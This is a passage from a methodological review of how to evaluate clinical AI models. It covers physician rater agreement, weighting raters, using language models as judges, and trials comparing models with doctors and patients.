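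According to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), the usual models for these corrections assume that a rater is equally severe on every subject and that the order of scoring does not affect severity. A GP who is strict about antibiotics but relaxed about scans breaks the first assumption, and a rater whose severity changes during scoring breaks the second. The models also assume that all the domains measure one underlying quality, which is doubtful for a scheme that covers both scientific correctness and bias.

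The Rasch model can also be used to check the scale itself. Each threshold should be higher than the one before, and if it isn't, raters are probably not using the levels as intended. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate hateful comments and found thresholds out of order on the violence question, even though agreement on that question was good (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758).

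Severity correction also treats strictness as an error. Krichevsky's specialist found the most factual errors in both sets of answers, and a correction would have pulled the specialist's marks towards those of two less experienced colleagues. The team should therefore read some of a strict rater's comments before adjusting their marks. The correction is also unlikely to settle individual disputes. In HealthBench, severity accounts for only about 4% of the variation within items (0.0043 of 0.11), so almost every disagreement would remain.

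### Weighting raters by reliability

Majority voting gives each physician equal weight, although one may be much better than another at spotting unsafe advice. The Dawid–Skene model estimates how accurate each physician is and weights their votes accordingly. Dawid and Skene (1979) devised it for errors in patient records, where nobody knows the true answer. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes a free R package that fits the model.

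The model assumes that each answer has one true category, such as safe or unsafe. For each rater, it estimates an error matrix, a table of how often the rater chooses each category when a given one is true. A common way to fit the model is to estimate the error matrices from a simple vote, use them to recalculate the probable category of each answer, and repeat both steps until the results settle.

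Suppose 20% of answers are unsafe. Dr A flags 90% of the unsafe ones, Drs B and C flag 50% each, and each doctor wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. If A flags an answer that B and C accept, the probability of this pattern is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.045 for unsafe answers and 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.036 for safe ones, so there is about a 55% chance that the answer is unsafe. A majority vote would have passed it. If B alone had flagged it, the chance would be only 12%.

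In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), Dawid–Skene recovered six to seven percentage points more correct labels than majority voting. The votes were simulated with a set accuracy for each annotator, so the data suited the model. Physicians' marks may not suit it, because the model assumes that raters make their mistakes independently once the true category is known. If three colleagues share a bad habit, they will agree with each other, and their agreement will raise the model's estimates of their accuracy.

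The assumption of one true category is the more serious problem for general practice. When two treatments are both defensible, the model treats the less popular choice as an error and gives less weight to the physicians who prefer it. The model is better suited to questions with a fixed answer, such as whether the response names the right GOLD stage, than to judgements of whether a plan is appropriate.

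The model also needs enough data. Two physicians who give yes-or-no verdicts on the same answers produce four counts, only three of them independent, but the model has to estimate five values (the share of unsafe answers and two error rates for each physician). Three physicians produce seven independent counts for seven estimates, which is only just enough. Pullin and colleagues warn that the classical fitting method often estimates error rates of exactly 0% or 100%, which are implausible. Their package avoids this by starting from a mild assumption that raters are better than chance. For a panel of three, the majority vote with a third-party review of safety disputes is easier to explain than the model and probably as good.

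### More cases or more raters

Every physician hour can go into a second opinion on an old case or a first opinion on a new one. If the raters are a sample of the physicians who might have done the job, the uncertainty of a model's average score is:

Error variance = case variance / number of cases + rater variance / number of raters + remaining variance / number of ratings

The standard error is the square root of the error variance. The table compares ways of allocating 90 yes-or-no ratings, using a case variance of 0.06, a rater variance of 0.005 and a remaining variance of 0.11. These values are close to what the HealthBench figures imply if each item counts as a case.

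| Plan | Cases | Raters | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three raters score every case | 30 | 3 | 0.070 |
| One rater scores every case | 90 | 1 | 0.083 |
| Three raters score 30 different cases each | 90 | 3 | 0.060 |
| Three raters share 15 cases and score 15 more each | 60 | 3 | 0.065 |

With a single rater, that person's severity accounts for nearly three-quarters of the error variance, so 90 cases give a worse estimate than 30 cases with three raters. Splitting the 90 cases among three raters is the most precise plan, because no rating repeats a case and the raters' severities partly cancel out. (The formula does not apply directly to the last plan, where some cases have three ratings and others one, but the same reasoning gives the figure.)

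More cases cannot make up for too few raters. With three raters, the standard error cannot fall below 0.041, the square root of 0.005 / 3, however many cases the team adds. Ten raters who each score 30 different cases would bring it to 0.033. If the variance in rater severity were 0.02 instead of 0.005, the standard error would be 0.148 for the single-rater plan and 0.092 for the split plan.

These figures apply to one model's average score. Comparing two models takes fewer raters if the same physicians score both on the same cases.

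The most precise plan can't be used to measure agreement, because no two physicians score the same case. The shared core in the last row makes this possible and raises the standard error only from 0.060 to 0.065. Fifteen shared cases are enough to reveal a badly worded criterion but too few for a precise kappa, so a team that wants to publish an agreement coefficient should use a larger core and accept a somewhat less precise average.

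## Using language models as raters

Physician scoring soon takes too long as a study grows. A study that tests four models on 100 patients at seven stages produces 2,800 answers. If two physicians each spend three minutes on every answer, they need 280 hours in total, and each additional model adds 70 hours. Many teams therefore let a language model do most of the scoring and have physicians check it.

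### What a model rater does

A model rater is a language model whose prompt contains the question, the answer to be scored, a reference answer or list of criteria, and the scoring instructions. It returns a verdict in a fixed format that a program can count. Philipp and colleagues gave nine model raters the same written guidelines as their ten physicians, including the option to abstain. Zheng and colleagues sent GPT-5.1 one criterion at a time. The model returned "met" or "not met" with a short reason, and the team counted unreadable replies as not met.

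A rater's judgments are limited by the information it receives. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, had three models score diagnoses of patients in a South African hospital. The raters received each diagnosis and the experts' reference diagnosis, but not the patient's record, so they could judge how well the two matched but could not tell whether the reference was wrong.

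### Comparing a model with a physician on equal terms

Comparing a model's verdicts with the physicians' majority verdict can make the model look more accurate than the physicians when it is less accurate. If each physician is right on 85% of answers, independently of the others, two physicians agree on about 75% of answers (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15). The majority of nine physicians is almost always right, so a model that is right on 80% of answers agrees with the majority about 80% of the time, which is more often than two physicians agree with each other.

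The solution is to compare each physician with a majority too. For MedQADE, the German benchmark, Philipp and colleagues left out one physician at a time, compared that physician's verdicts with the majority of the other nine, and averaged the ten results. They compared each model with the majority of all ten physicians. This is nearly fair, though a majority of ten is slightly more stable than a majority of nine. Comparing the models with the same nine physicians in each round would remove the difference.

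The comparison used only the 200 of MedQADE's 3,800 question sets that all ten physicians had rated.

| Rater | Kappa with the physicians' majority | Share of answers on which it abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Left-out physician (average of ten) | 0.709 | Median 2.7% on the easiest questions, 13.7% on the hardest |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.694 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.616 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.560 | 0.5% |
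| Qwen3-4B | 0.444 | 4.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.327 | 6.4% |

Gemini 3 Flash scored slightly below the typical physician's kappa of 0.709. The 95% interval for Gemini runs from 0.619 to 0.754, so the model could be clearly worse than a typical physician or a little better. The mean kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.612, but comparing Gemini with that figure would wrongly suggest that it beat the physicians. A majority vote of five models did no better than Gemini alone.

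These answers were also much easier to judge than a treatment plan, because each question was a sentence with one gap and the tested models had to supply only the missing term, such as "insulin". The result supports using a model to check short answers against a reference, but gives little evidence of how well a model would score several paragraphs of advice.

Physicians abstained more often as questions got harder, but seven of the nine models abstained on at most 0.51% of answers. The other two were the least accurate, and they abstained about as often on easy questions as on hard ones. A team therefore can't rely on a model rater to pass difficult answers to a physician, but it can send a physician the answers on which two models from different developers disagree.

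### Do models favour their own answers?

Philipp and colleagues compared each model's verdicts on its own answers with those of models from other families. Four of five models rated their own answers more favourably than the other families' models did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. Qwen3-4B rated its own 4 points less favourably. In five of six comparisons, raters also favoured answers from another model in their own family.

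Part of this gap may be leniency toward all answers. If a model passes 10 points more of its own answers than other raters do, but also 8 points more of everyone else's, only 2 points are self-preference. The published calculation uses only answers from the rater or its model family, so it cannot separate leniency from self-preference. Either way, a model that marks its own work would get scores that are too high.

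Two studies of larger models found no self-preference. Buckley and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 score one another's answers on four tasks, and Bassett and colleagues checked their panel of three raters, all of which were among the ten models tested. Self-preference may therefore depend on the model or the task. The safest choice is a rater from a family that is not in the test. If that is impossible, the team can compare the rater's scores with physicians' scores to see whether it scores its own family more generously than others.

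### One rater, several scoring schemes

A model that agrees well with physicians under one scoring scheme may agree poorly under another. Buckley and colleagues collected 9,217 physician scores from seven earlier studies and gave eight models the published scoring instructions. They counted a model's score as agreeing with the physicians' if the two differed by at most one point on the Bond scale, or by at most 10% of the maximum score on the other schemes.

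| Scheme and cases | Two physicians | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Trained rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond scale, published puzzles | 92% | 74% | 83% | 87% | 92% |
| Bond scale, emergency patients | 88% | 91% | 86% | 87% | 91% |
| R-IDEA, written reasoning | 77% | 82% | 78% | 75% | 81% |
| 19-point scheme, diagnosis | 67% | 28% | 68% | 30% | 61% |
| Answer keys, management decisions | 95% | 84% | 80% | 71% | 80% |

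No untrained model matched the physicians on all five tasks. When scoring the same answers with the same instructions on the 19-point scheme, Gemini gave the same average score as the physicians (74%), while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. A study that used Claude as the rater would have reported much lower diagnostic performance than one that used Gemini.

A fixed correction for strictness would not solve this, because Claude gave lower average scores than the physicians on the published puzzles (71% against 88%) but higher ones on the emergency patients (82% against 78%). The scale was the same, and only the cases and answers differed.

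The last column shows PrecepTron, an open model that the team fine-tuned (trained further) on physicians' scores. Training used answers to between 2 and 46 cases per task. For the 19-point scheme, training on 93 scored answers to two cases raised agreement from 46% to 61%. Putting five scored examples in the prompt instead did not help consistently, and on R-IDEA it lowered agreement from 76% to 67%. The training set needs both poor and good answers. When the team did not balance it, the model's scores shifted towards the most common ones, and weighted kappa on R-IDEA fell from 0.72 to 0.51.

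PrecepTron matched or beat the physicians on only three of five tasks, although the abstract describes physician-level scoring across tasks. It trailed them by 15 points on management decisions, the task closest to the treatment and follow-up stages of general practice, though the gap in weighted kappa was smaller (0.78 against 0.90). On the emergency cases, its agreement rose with training while its kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60, so a team should check both agreement and kappa.

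A rater trained on physicians' scores reproduces those physicians' preferences. Buckley and colleagues used PrecepTron to rescore the answers from five well-known studies and obtained the same main findings. This shows that the rater had learned the original physicians' standard, but not that the standard was right. A general practice network could train a rater on scores from its own doctors so that it applies their standard. PrecepTron also runs on a single powerful graphics processor, so patient records can stay on site.

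### A jury of models against a second panel of doctors

Bassett and colleagues needed more than 10,000 scores to evaluate ten models on 300 patients. Panels of two specialists agreed on a reference diagnosis for each patient, then scored one randomly chosen model answer from 1 to 5 in four domains. A jury of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored every answer, and the team averaged the three scores. A separate human panel rescored 30 of the answers scored by the first panels. The table compares the jury and the second panel with the first panels.

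| Domain | Jury, kappa | Second panel, kappa | Jury, rank correlation | Second panel, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Possible diagnoses | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Reasoning | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Patient safety | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

The jury's rankings of the answers were much closer to the first panels' rankings than the second panel's were, but its kappa was only slightly higher. The second panel's figures are imprecise because they come from only 30 answers, compared with 300 for the jury. Both kappas are low for safety, where the doctors barely agreed with each other, so matching their level of agreement is a low standard for the jury.

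The jury was also about one point stricter than the panels. The team corrected this with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from the jury's scores to the panels' scores without changing their order. Because no score can exceed 5, the correction narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 29% to 13%. Before the correction, 29 of GPT-5.1's 288 answers fell below the cutoff for a severe safety risk. Afterwards only one did, although the team had raised the cutoff from 2 to 2.5. Such choices affect the measured rate of dangerous answers much more than the ranking of models.

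### Criteria written by models

Models can also write the criteria. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) had 20 clinicians write 1,646 rubrics, or lists of weighted criteria, for 823 segments of consultations. OpenAI's o3 wrote one more rubric for each segment. A model used all the rubrics to score notes by Hyperscribe, a program that turns a recorded consultation into entries in the patient's chart.

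Each clinician's list had to pass a test that would work for any scoring scheme. The clinician first picked the best and worst of several notes. The team accepted the list only if the best note's lowest score in three runs was higher than the worst note's highest score. Of 5,797 lists, 3,060 passed. The model's lists did not have to pass this test.

The team then used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, to compare how two lists ranked the same ten notes. For the first four versions of Hyperscribe, median tau was 0.47 to 0.57 between two clinicians' lists and 0.34 to 0.44 between a clinician's list and the model's. For the last three versions, the two ranges were similar, at 0.38 to 0.43 between clinicians and 0.42 to 0.46 between a clinician and the model.

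About two-thirds of the change came from clinicians agreeing less with each other. By then the notes had a median score of about 95%, so there was little difference between them to rank. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this ceiling effect but argue that it cannot explain why agreement with the model's lists rose. That is a fair point, but the rise was only about 0.06 on average. Every list, whoever wrote it, also had to include one criterion on completeness and one on repetition, which made the lists more alike.

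A clinician's list of criteria took 17.7 minutes to write and cost about $29.50, while the model's cost about $0.02. But the lists were used to judge whether a note recorded the consultation faithfully, which is a different task from deciding what a GP should do for a breathless smoker. Hyperscribe's maker also funded the study. For a care-pathway study, a model can draft criteria for a clinician to edit, provided the clinician writes down the essential items before seeing the draft.

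### Missing advice

Most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in medical advice were omissions, which model raters are poor at detecting. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested this in August 2026 with 500 pairs of clinical notes. One note in each pair was sound, and the other had a single flaw, which was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202.

The researchers measured how often a rater gave the flawed note the lower score, counting ties as half, so guessing yields 0.50. Eight versions of a model rater scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 on missing ones. Without the sound note for comparison, the raters did worse. When the instructions asked about completeness and allowed only a yes or no answer, the raters flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of sound notes. Rewording the prompt, asking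 eight times and having a program improve the prompt did not produce a usable detector.

A likely reason is that the rater can check an added error against the conversation, but a question like "Is anything missing?" doesn't point it to anything specific. Results improved when the rater first listed the facts from the conversation and then looked for each one in the note. One version detected 24.6% of omissions with 2.7% false alarms, and another detected 36.9% with 6.2%, so both still missed most omissions.

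Criterion lists, written in advance, also help raters notice omissions. A rater that gives one mark for content may well overlook that the answer for the invented smoker never mentions stopping smoking. The question "Does the answer offer help to stop smoking?" is much easier. The study was about checking notes against conversations, so its percentages don't carry over to medical advice, but model raters should get specific criteria wherever an omission could do harm. They will still miss any omission that the list's writer did not foresee.

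### Is agreement with physicians enough?

It is reasonable to require that a model rater agree with physicians at least as well as physicians agree with each other, but meeting this requirement does not guarantee that the rater is good enough. Teams often argue that it is enough, because replacing a physician with the model would then add no more disagreement than replacing one physician with another.

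Suppose 10% of answers lack a vital warning, and two physicians each independently spot half of these. The physicians disagree with each other on 5% of all answers. A model that never spots a missing warning also disagrees with each physician on 5% of answers. Its agreement with them is therefore 95%, the same as their agreement with each other, although it finds none of the missing warnings and the two physicians together find three-quarters. Kappa for this criterion would show the difference, at 0.47 between the physicians and 0 between the model and either physician, but a kappa pooled over dozens of criteria could easily hide it.

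The measure of agreement can also be too loose. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), a study of a system that writes case reports on rare diseases, counted a model and a clinician as agreeing if their scores were within two points on a ten-point scale. They agreed on 23 to 26 of 30 assessments in each domain. If both had picked scores at random between 6 and 9, they would have agreed on about 26. The weighted kappa of 0.76 for clinical coherence is better evidence of agreement, though it comes from only ten cases.

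Raters with the same error rate can also affect results differently. In MedQADE, a left-out physician and the best model each differed from the majority on about 12% of answers. When ten physicians share the work, many of their errors cancel out. A single model rater scores everything, so if all its errors favoured one tested model, that model's score would rise by about 12 points.

A rater is more likely to miss a tested model's error when both learned it in training. If both learned an outdated COPD guideline, for example, both will accept its advice. Bassett and colleagues found that the ten tested models tended to do well and badly on the same patients, with correlations of around 0.59, and that models from the same developer were often more alike. Some of this correlation reflects hard cases, but the ratings of three jurors from three companies are still not independent.

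Physicians can also share errors. Bassett and colleagues asked their most senior specialists for a new diagnosis of the 20 patients on whom the models and the first panels disagreed most. Nine of the ten models scored higher against that diagnosis than the first panels did. This shows that a disagreement is not necessarily the model's mistake, but it is weak evidence that the models are better. The cases were chosen for disagreement, the specialists could see both earlier diagnoses, and the jury did the scoring.

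A better test uses errors known in advance. A clinician takes sound answers and introduces one fault into each, such as a wrong dose, an unnecessary scan or a deleted warning. The model then scores both versions, mixed in with other answers. The share of faults it catches does not depend on any physician's later opinion, and physicians can score the same answers to show how many faults they would catch.

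### Replace, screen or supplement

A model can replace physicians as a rater where the criteria are specific, the answer is fixed and the team has validated the model on the same kind of answer. For example, it can check whether a response names COPD, gives the right GOLD stage or sets a follow-up date. Under the same conditions, it can also compare successive versions of a product or score repeated runs.

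A team can correct a model rater's average score if physicians score a random sample of the same answers. Suppose the rater passes 60% of 4,000 answers. On a random 400 of them that physicians also scored, the rater passes 61% and the physicians pass 66%. The rater is 5 points stricter than the physicians, so the corrected pass rate is 65%. The team has to calculate this correction separately for each tested model, because the rater may be strict with one and lenient with another.

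In screening, the model rates every answer and physicians read only those it flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are dangerous, and the model flags 80% of them along with 10% of the others. The physicians then read 135 answers instead of 1,000, but 10 dangerous ones remain among the 865 they do not read. A random sample of 100 of these would probably contain one or none, and even if it contained none, as many as 25 of the 865 could be dangerous. Screening is therefore useful for finding examples of dangerous advice, but it provides only weak evidence that little is left.

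A language model should only supplement physicians in rating treatment plans, harm and anything on which physicians often disagree. The physicians' scores give the main result, and the model's scores extend it to more cases or runs.

### Checks to repeat

Zheng and colleagues tested their raters only on answers from 11 models that had played no part in training, so their validation applies only to those conditions. GPT-5.1 marked only 36.9% of criteria as met, while both groups of physicians marked more than half. A small model trained on physicians' decisions agreed more closely with both groups than GPT-5.1 did. When the two raters scored the full benchmark, they shared four of their top five models but only two of their top three, so the ranking depended partly on the rater.

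| What changes | What can go wrong | Check to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model | Longer answers, a new style, or a model from the rater's own family | Physicians score a random sample of the new model's answers, and the team compares strictness with earlier models |
| The stage of care | A rater that is accurate on diagnoses may be poor on treatment | New physician scores and planted errors for that stage |
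| The language or country | Different terms, drugs and guidelines | Local physicians score answers in the local language |
| The rater or its prompt | The developer updates the model, or a reworded instruction changes its strictness | Rerun a stored set of physician-scored answers |
| The guideline | The reference and the rater's knowledge may both be out of date | Update the criteria, then plant some answers that follow the old edition |

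Buckley and colleagues suggest starting with 50 to 100 answers, including both weak and strong ones, and having at least two physicians rate each. Answers about the same patient must not appear in both the training and the test set. A hundred answers are enough to show that a rater is far too strict, but with agreement near 85%, the 95% confidence interval is still about 77% to 91%. To claim that a model rates as well as physicians do, a team needs several hundred answers, spread over many patients.

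## Comparing the model with doctors and with real consultations

After scoring its model, a team usually wants to know whether doctors would have done better. The team can give doctors the same cases, or let them use the model and see whether their answers improve. Finding out what happens to patients requires studying real consultations.

### What a fair comparison needs

The doctors and the model need the same facts about each patient and the same chance to find out more, but identical conditions can still favour one side. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, point out that in earlier tests of AMIE, Google's conversational medical system, doctors could communicate with simulated patients only by text. One of these tests, reported in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, compared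 AMIE with 21 primary care doctors on 100 invented cases, each with several visits. Typing suits a chatbot better than a GP, who would normally hear and examine the patient. Conditions should be identical in a study of reasoning, but a team choosing between two ways of running a clinic should let each side work as it normally does.

Doctors also need realistic time and their usual references, which raised physicians' scores by 14 points in Microsoft's study. The doctors tested should be similar to those who would use the model, since GPBench's conclusions about its models depended on how experienced the GPs were. The same raters should score the doctors' and the model's answers without knowing who wrote each one.

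Finally, the team should choose its main outcome before it sees any results. Suppose a model and a group of doctors are equally good, and a team compares them on 20 unrelated measures. At the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one difference will look statistically significant. If the team chooses its main outcome afterwards, it could pick a measure on which the difference arose by chance.

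### The Polish primary-care study

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* is a good study for practising these checks because its main result is striking and the paper describes its weaknesses in detail. Doctorina, a commercial system for patients, held 150 typed consultations in Polish with a simulated patient. Eight physicians held 30 each, and four standalone models attempted all 150. The table shows how often each named the designated diagnosis first, how often its first choice was either that diagnosis or an accepted alternative, and its scores out of 100 for tests and treatment.

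| | Designated diagnosis | Designated or accepted | Tests | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 97.3% | 89.4 | 83.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 91.3% | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.0% | 90.3 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 70.7% | 82.0% | 80.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 66.7% | 78.7% | 72.1 | 62.9 |
| Physicians | 57.0% | 85.0% | 66.9 | 61.2 |

Doctorina outscored the physicians by 25.0 percentage points on the designated diagnosis (95% interval 17.7 to 32.7), but by only 12.3 points when accepted alternatives also counted. On this broader measure, the physicians did better than GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini. The physicians gave the designated diagnosis 57% of the time, which is close to how often El-Osta's GPs matched the Royal College group's first choice. Some of the 25-point lead therefore probably reflects how the case authors ranked several reasonable diagnoses.

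The physicians worked under harder conditions than a GP normally would. They had about six hours for 30 cases, or 12 minutes each, and had to type their questions and work without references. If references had helped them as much as they helped Microsoft's physicians, Doctorina's lead would shrink to about 11 points, though physicians have less to look up for common conditions than for journal puzzles. Doctorina's lead over individual physicians ranged from 6.7 to 46.7 points. With 30 cases each, chance alone would produce much of that spread, but the published interval reflects only the choice of cases, not the choice of physicians. Three of the eight physicians were second-year residents.

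Six of the nine authors declare ties to Doctorina, and one of them is a co-founder. Outside clinicians wrote the cases and an independent observer watched the physicians' session, which guards against some kinds of influence. But the raters could see where each answer came from, and the team kept only one rating per answer, so agreement between raters cannot be calculated.

Rater bias could more easily explain the gap in treatment than the gap in diagnosis. To create a 25-point gap in diagnosis between two equally good sides, the raters would have had to misjudge about one answer in eight on each side, always in Doctorina's favour. That is unlikely when the task is to decide whether two diagnoses match. The 22.6-point gap in treatment is slightly less than one level on the five-level scale, and Krichevsky's raters differed by a whole level on the quality of the same answers.

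The rival models' results provide another check for rater bias. The raters had no obvious reason to favor the company's competitors, yet Kimi and Opus also beat the physicians on the designated diagnosis, by 22 and 17 points. A general preference for complete, tidy answers could have raised every model's scores for treatment plans, but it would hardly affect whether a diagnosis matched the designated one.

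The ranking among the models is much less certain. Doctorina is a finished product with its own instructions and several cooperating components, while each standalone model was only told to pretend to be a doctor and consult a patient. The standalone models also held their consultations more than two months later, and different reviewers scored them in a separate round.

OpenAI's o3 also played the patient, and the same model ran the component of Doctorina that acts as the doctor. Because both sides used the same model, each may have interpreted the other's messages unusually well. Doctorina came first on diagnosis against newer rivals despite running on OpenAI models from 2025, which may reflect its design or this advantage. Repeating the test with another model as the patient would help to show which.

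Doctorina went through the cases four times. The team excluded two runs because, according to the company's development lead, they came from a different version of the software. Of the other two, it used the one with more valid outputs for its main results. Failed outputs score zero, so this rule tends to pick the better-scoring run. The choice hardly affects the comparison with physicians, because Doctorina still leads them by 23.7 points on the designated diagnosis in the other run. It matters more in the comparison with Opus, whose lead in treatment grows from 2.9 points, which could be chance, to 8.3 points (4.0 to 12.8) in the other run.

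The team also settled its main analysis after collecting the data. The original protocol had two main outcomes, the accuracy of the first diagnosis and of the top three. The team kept the first but replaced the second because the raters had recorded something different from top-three accuracy. The change does little to weaken the first-diagnosis result, since that was a main outcome from the start and its interval begins at 17.7 points. It gives more reason to doubt small differences, such as Doctorina's 8-point lead over Opus in first-diagnosis accuracy (0.7 to 15.3), because the table contains 20 comparisons with Doctorina and the team did not correct for multiple comparisons.

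The study is therefore evidence that recent models name the expected diagnosis more often than doctors who type their questions and work from memory. It does not show that Doctorina would outperform doctors by 25 points in a clinic, or that it is better than Kimi or Opus.

### Doctors who use a model

The 2024 diagnostic trial by Goh and colleagues showed that a model's own score poorly predicts how well doctors will perform with it. Physicians gained 2 points from using GPT-4 (95% interval −4 to 8). Sánchez reads this interval as ruling out a large benefit but not a modest one.

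The trial provides limited evidence about general practice because only one of the 50 physicians was a family doctor and the model's 92% score comes from three runs on six cases. The researchers had refined the model's prompt, while the physicians received no training in prompting. Listing findings for the 19-point scheme also takes doctors time but requires no effort from a model. Two raters scored each answer without knowing which group it came from, and their weighted kappa was 0.66. Goh's team suggested that the doctors prompted badly or stuck to their first impressions, but Sánchez notes that nobody tested these explanations.

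A second trial found that physicians made better decisions about treatment and other management with GPT-4. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, gave 92 physicians five cases that had no single right answer. For each case, five experts had agreed on a list of reasonable answers. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. A score of 40% is not a failing mark, because the lists included every reasonable answer.

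The graders' scores agreed to within 10% on 328 of the 400 completed cases (82%). The pooled kappa was 0.80, but it ranged from 0.58 to 0.90 for individual cases. Good agreement does not show whether the doctors' decisions improved, because the graders took no points off for wrong answers. Goh and colleagues accept that the group with GPT-4 may have scored higher just by writing more. That group also spent about two minutes longer on each case, and the extra thought may have helped.

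It may also matter whether the doctor or the model answers first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested a version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis with the doctor's and commented on the differences. Doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%, and those who wrote their own answer first scored 82% after seeing the model's. The second group had scored 75% on their first answers, which is the study's figure for doctors without a model, so part of their 6.8-point gain may come from having another look at the case. In the transcripts, the model did not always seem to keep its "independent" analysis separate from what the doctor had written, which would make it a weaker second opinion.

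In a Pakistani trial, 58 physicians averaged 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional resources, according to LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers ran the trial. All the participants had received training in AI, according to the preprint, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. The gain was much larger than in the American trial, possibly because of this training, the newer model or the doctors' lower starting point.

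The trial closest to general practice comes from Spain. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient, using 40 deliberately difficult cases. In some consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The doctors could not use other references, with or without the assistant. At least one author is affiliated with the assistant's maker.

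| Trial | Doctors | Score | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 50 | 19-point scheme, median | 74% | 76% |
| Goh and colleagues, management | 92 | Case answer keys, mean | 35.7% | 43.0% |
| Everett and colleagues | 70 | 19-point scheme, mean | 75% | 82% or 85% |
| Pakistani trial | 58 | Diagnostic reasoning, mean | 43% | 71% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 13 | Right diagnosis among three | 62.3% | 74.6% |

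All five trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which current models far outperform, so the size of these gains is out of date. The ways doctors fail to benefit from good advice, or accept bad advice, are more likely to persist. In Wu and colleagues' 2026 trial, which used GPT-5.4, physicians still scored below the leading models alone.

An overall gain in accuracy doesn't show how often doctors ignored a model's correct advice or followed its wrong advice. Suppose a doctor alone is right on 70 of 100 cases and a model on 85, including 25 of the 30 that the doctor misses. If the doctor accepts 10 of those 25 corrections and abandons 3 right answers for the model's wrong ones, the doctor's final score is 77. A trial that reports only the 7-point gain leaves out the 15 ignored corrections and the 3 new errors. Researchers can count both if each doctor answers before and after seeing the model's advice.

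When a doctor gives the same wrong diagnosis as an assistant, the assistant may not have caused the error, because the doctor might have reached that diagnosis without help. Cusacovich and colleagues also ran the assistant during the unassisted consultations, hidden from the doctors. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not. The difference could be chance (P = .09), but without the hidden run the whole 55.8% might have looked like over-reliance.

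Participants also must not expect errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each judged 16 questions about skin conditions using a model that was wrong on some of them. The invitation did not mention the errors, so the physicians had no special reason to be suspicious. Their accuracy improved, but they also relied on the model when it was wrong.

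### Members of the public

Patients have less medical knowledge than doctors to help them judge a model's advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults invented medical scenarios. Participants had to name the conditions they suspected and choose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. One group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches, and the other groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+.

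When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action and were less likely to name a relevant condition.

In the transcripts, accuracy was lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because participants left out symptoms. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely. Second, participants failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which about a third were correct, and the participants' final lists were barely more accurate.

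These models date from 2024, and a better one might ask for the missing symptoms. The lesson about test design is more lasting. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models playing the participants, and these simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. They also found different scenarios hard than people did. The problem may be smaller in the Polish study and Microsoft's benchmark, where the simulated patients only answered questions and made no decisions. Even so, a model playing a patient can make a consultation easier by answering more clearly than a worried or forgetful person would.

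### Patients in real clinics

Brodeur, Koshy and their team tested AMIE with real patients at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. Patients with an urgent complaint chatted with AMIE up to five days before their appointment. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses for them to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript. A physician watched every chat by video link and could stop it. The supervising physicians never needed to stop a chat, but they clarified or corrected something on three occasions.

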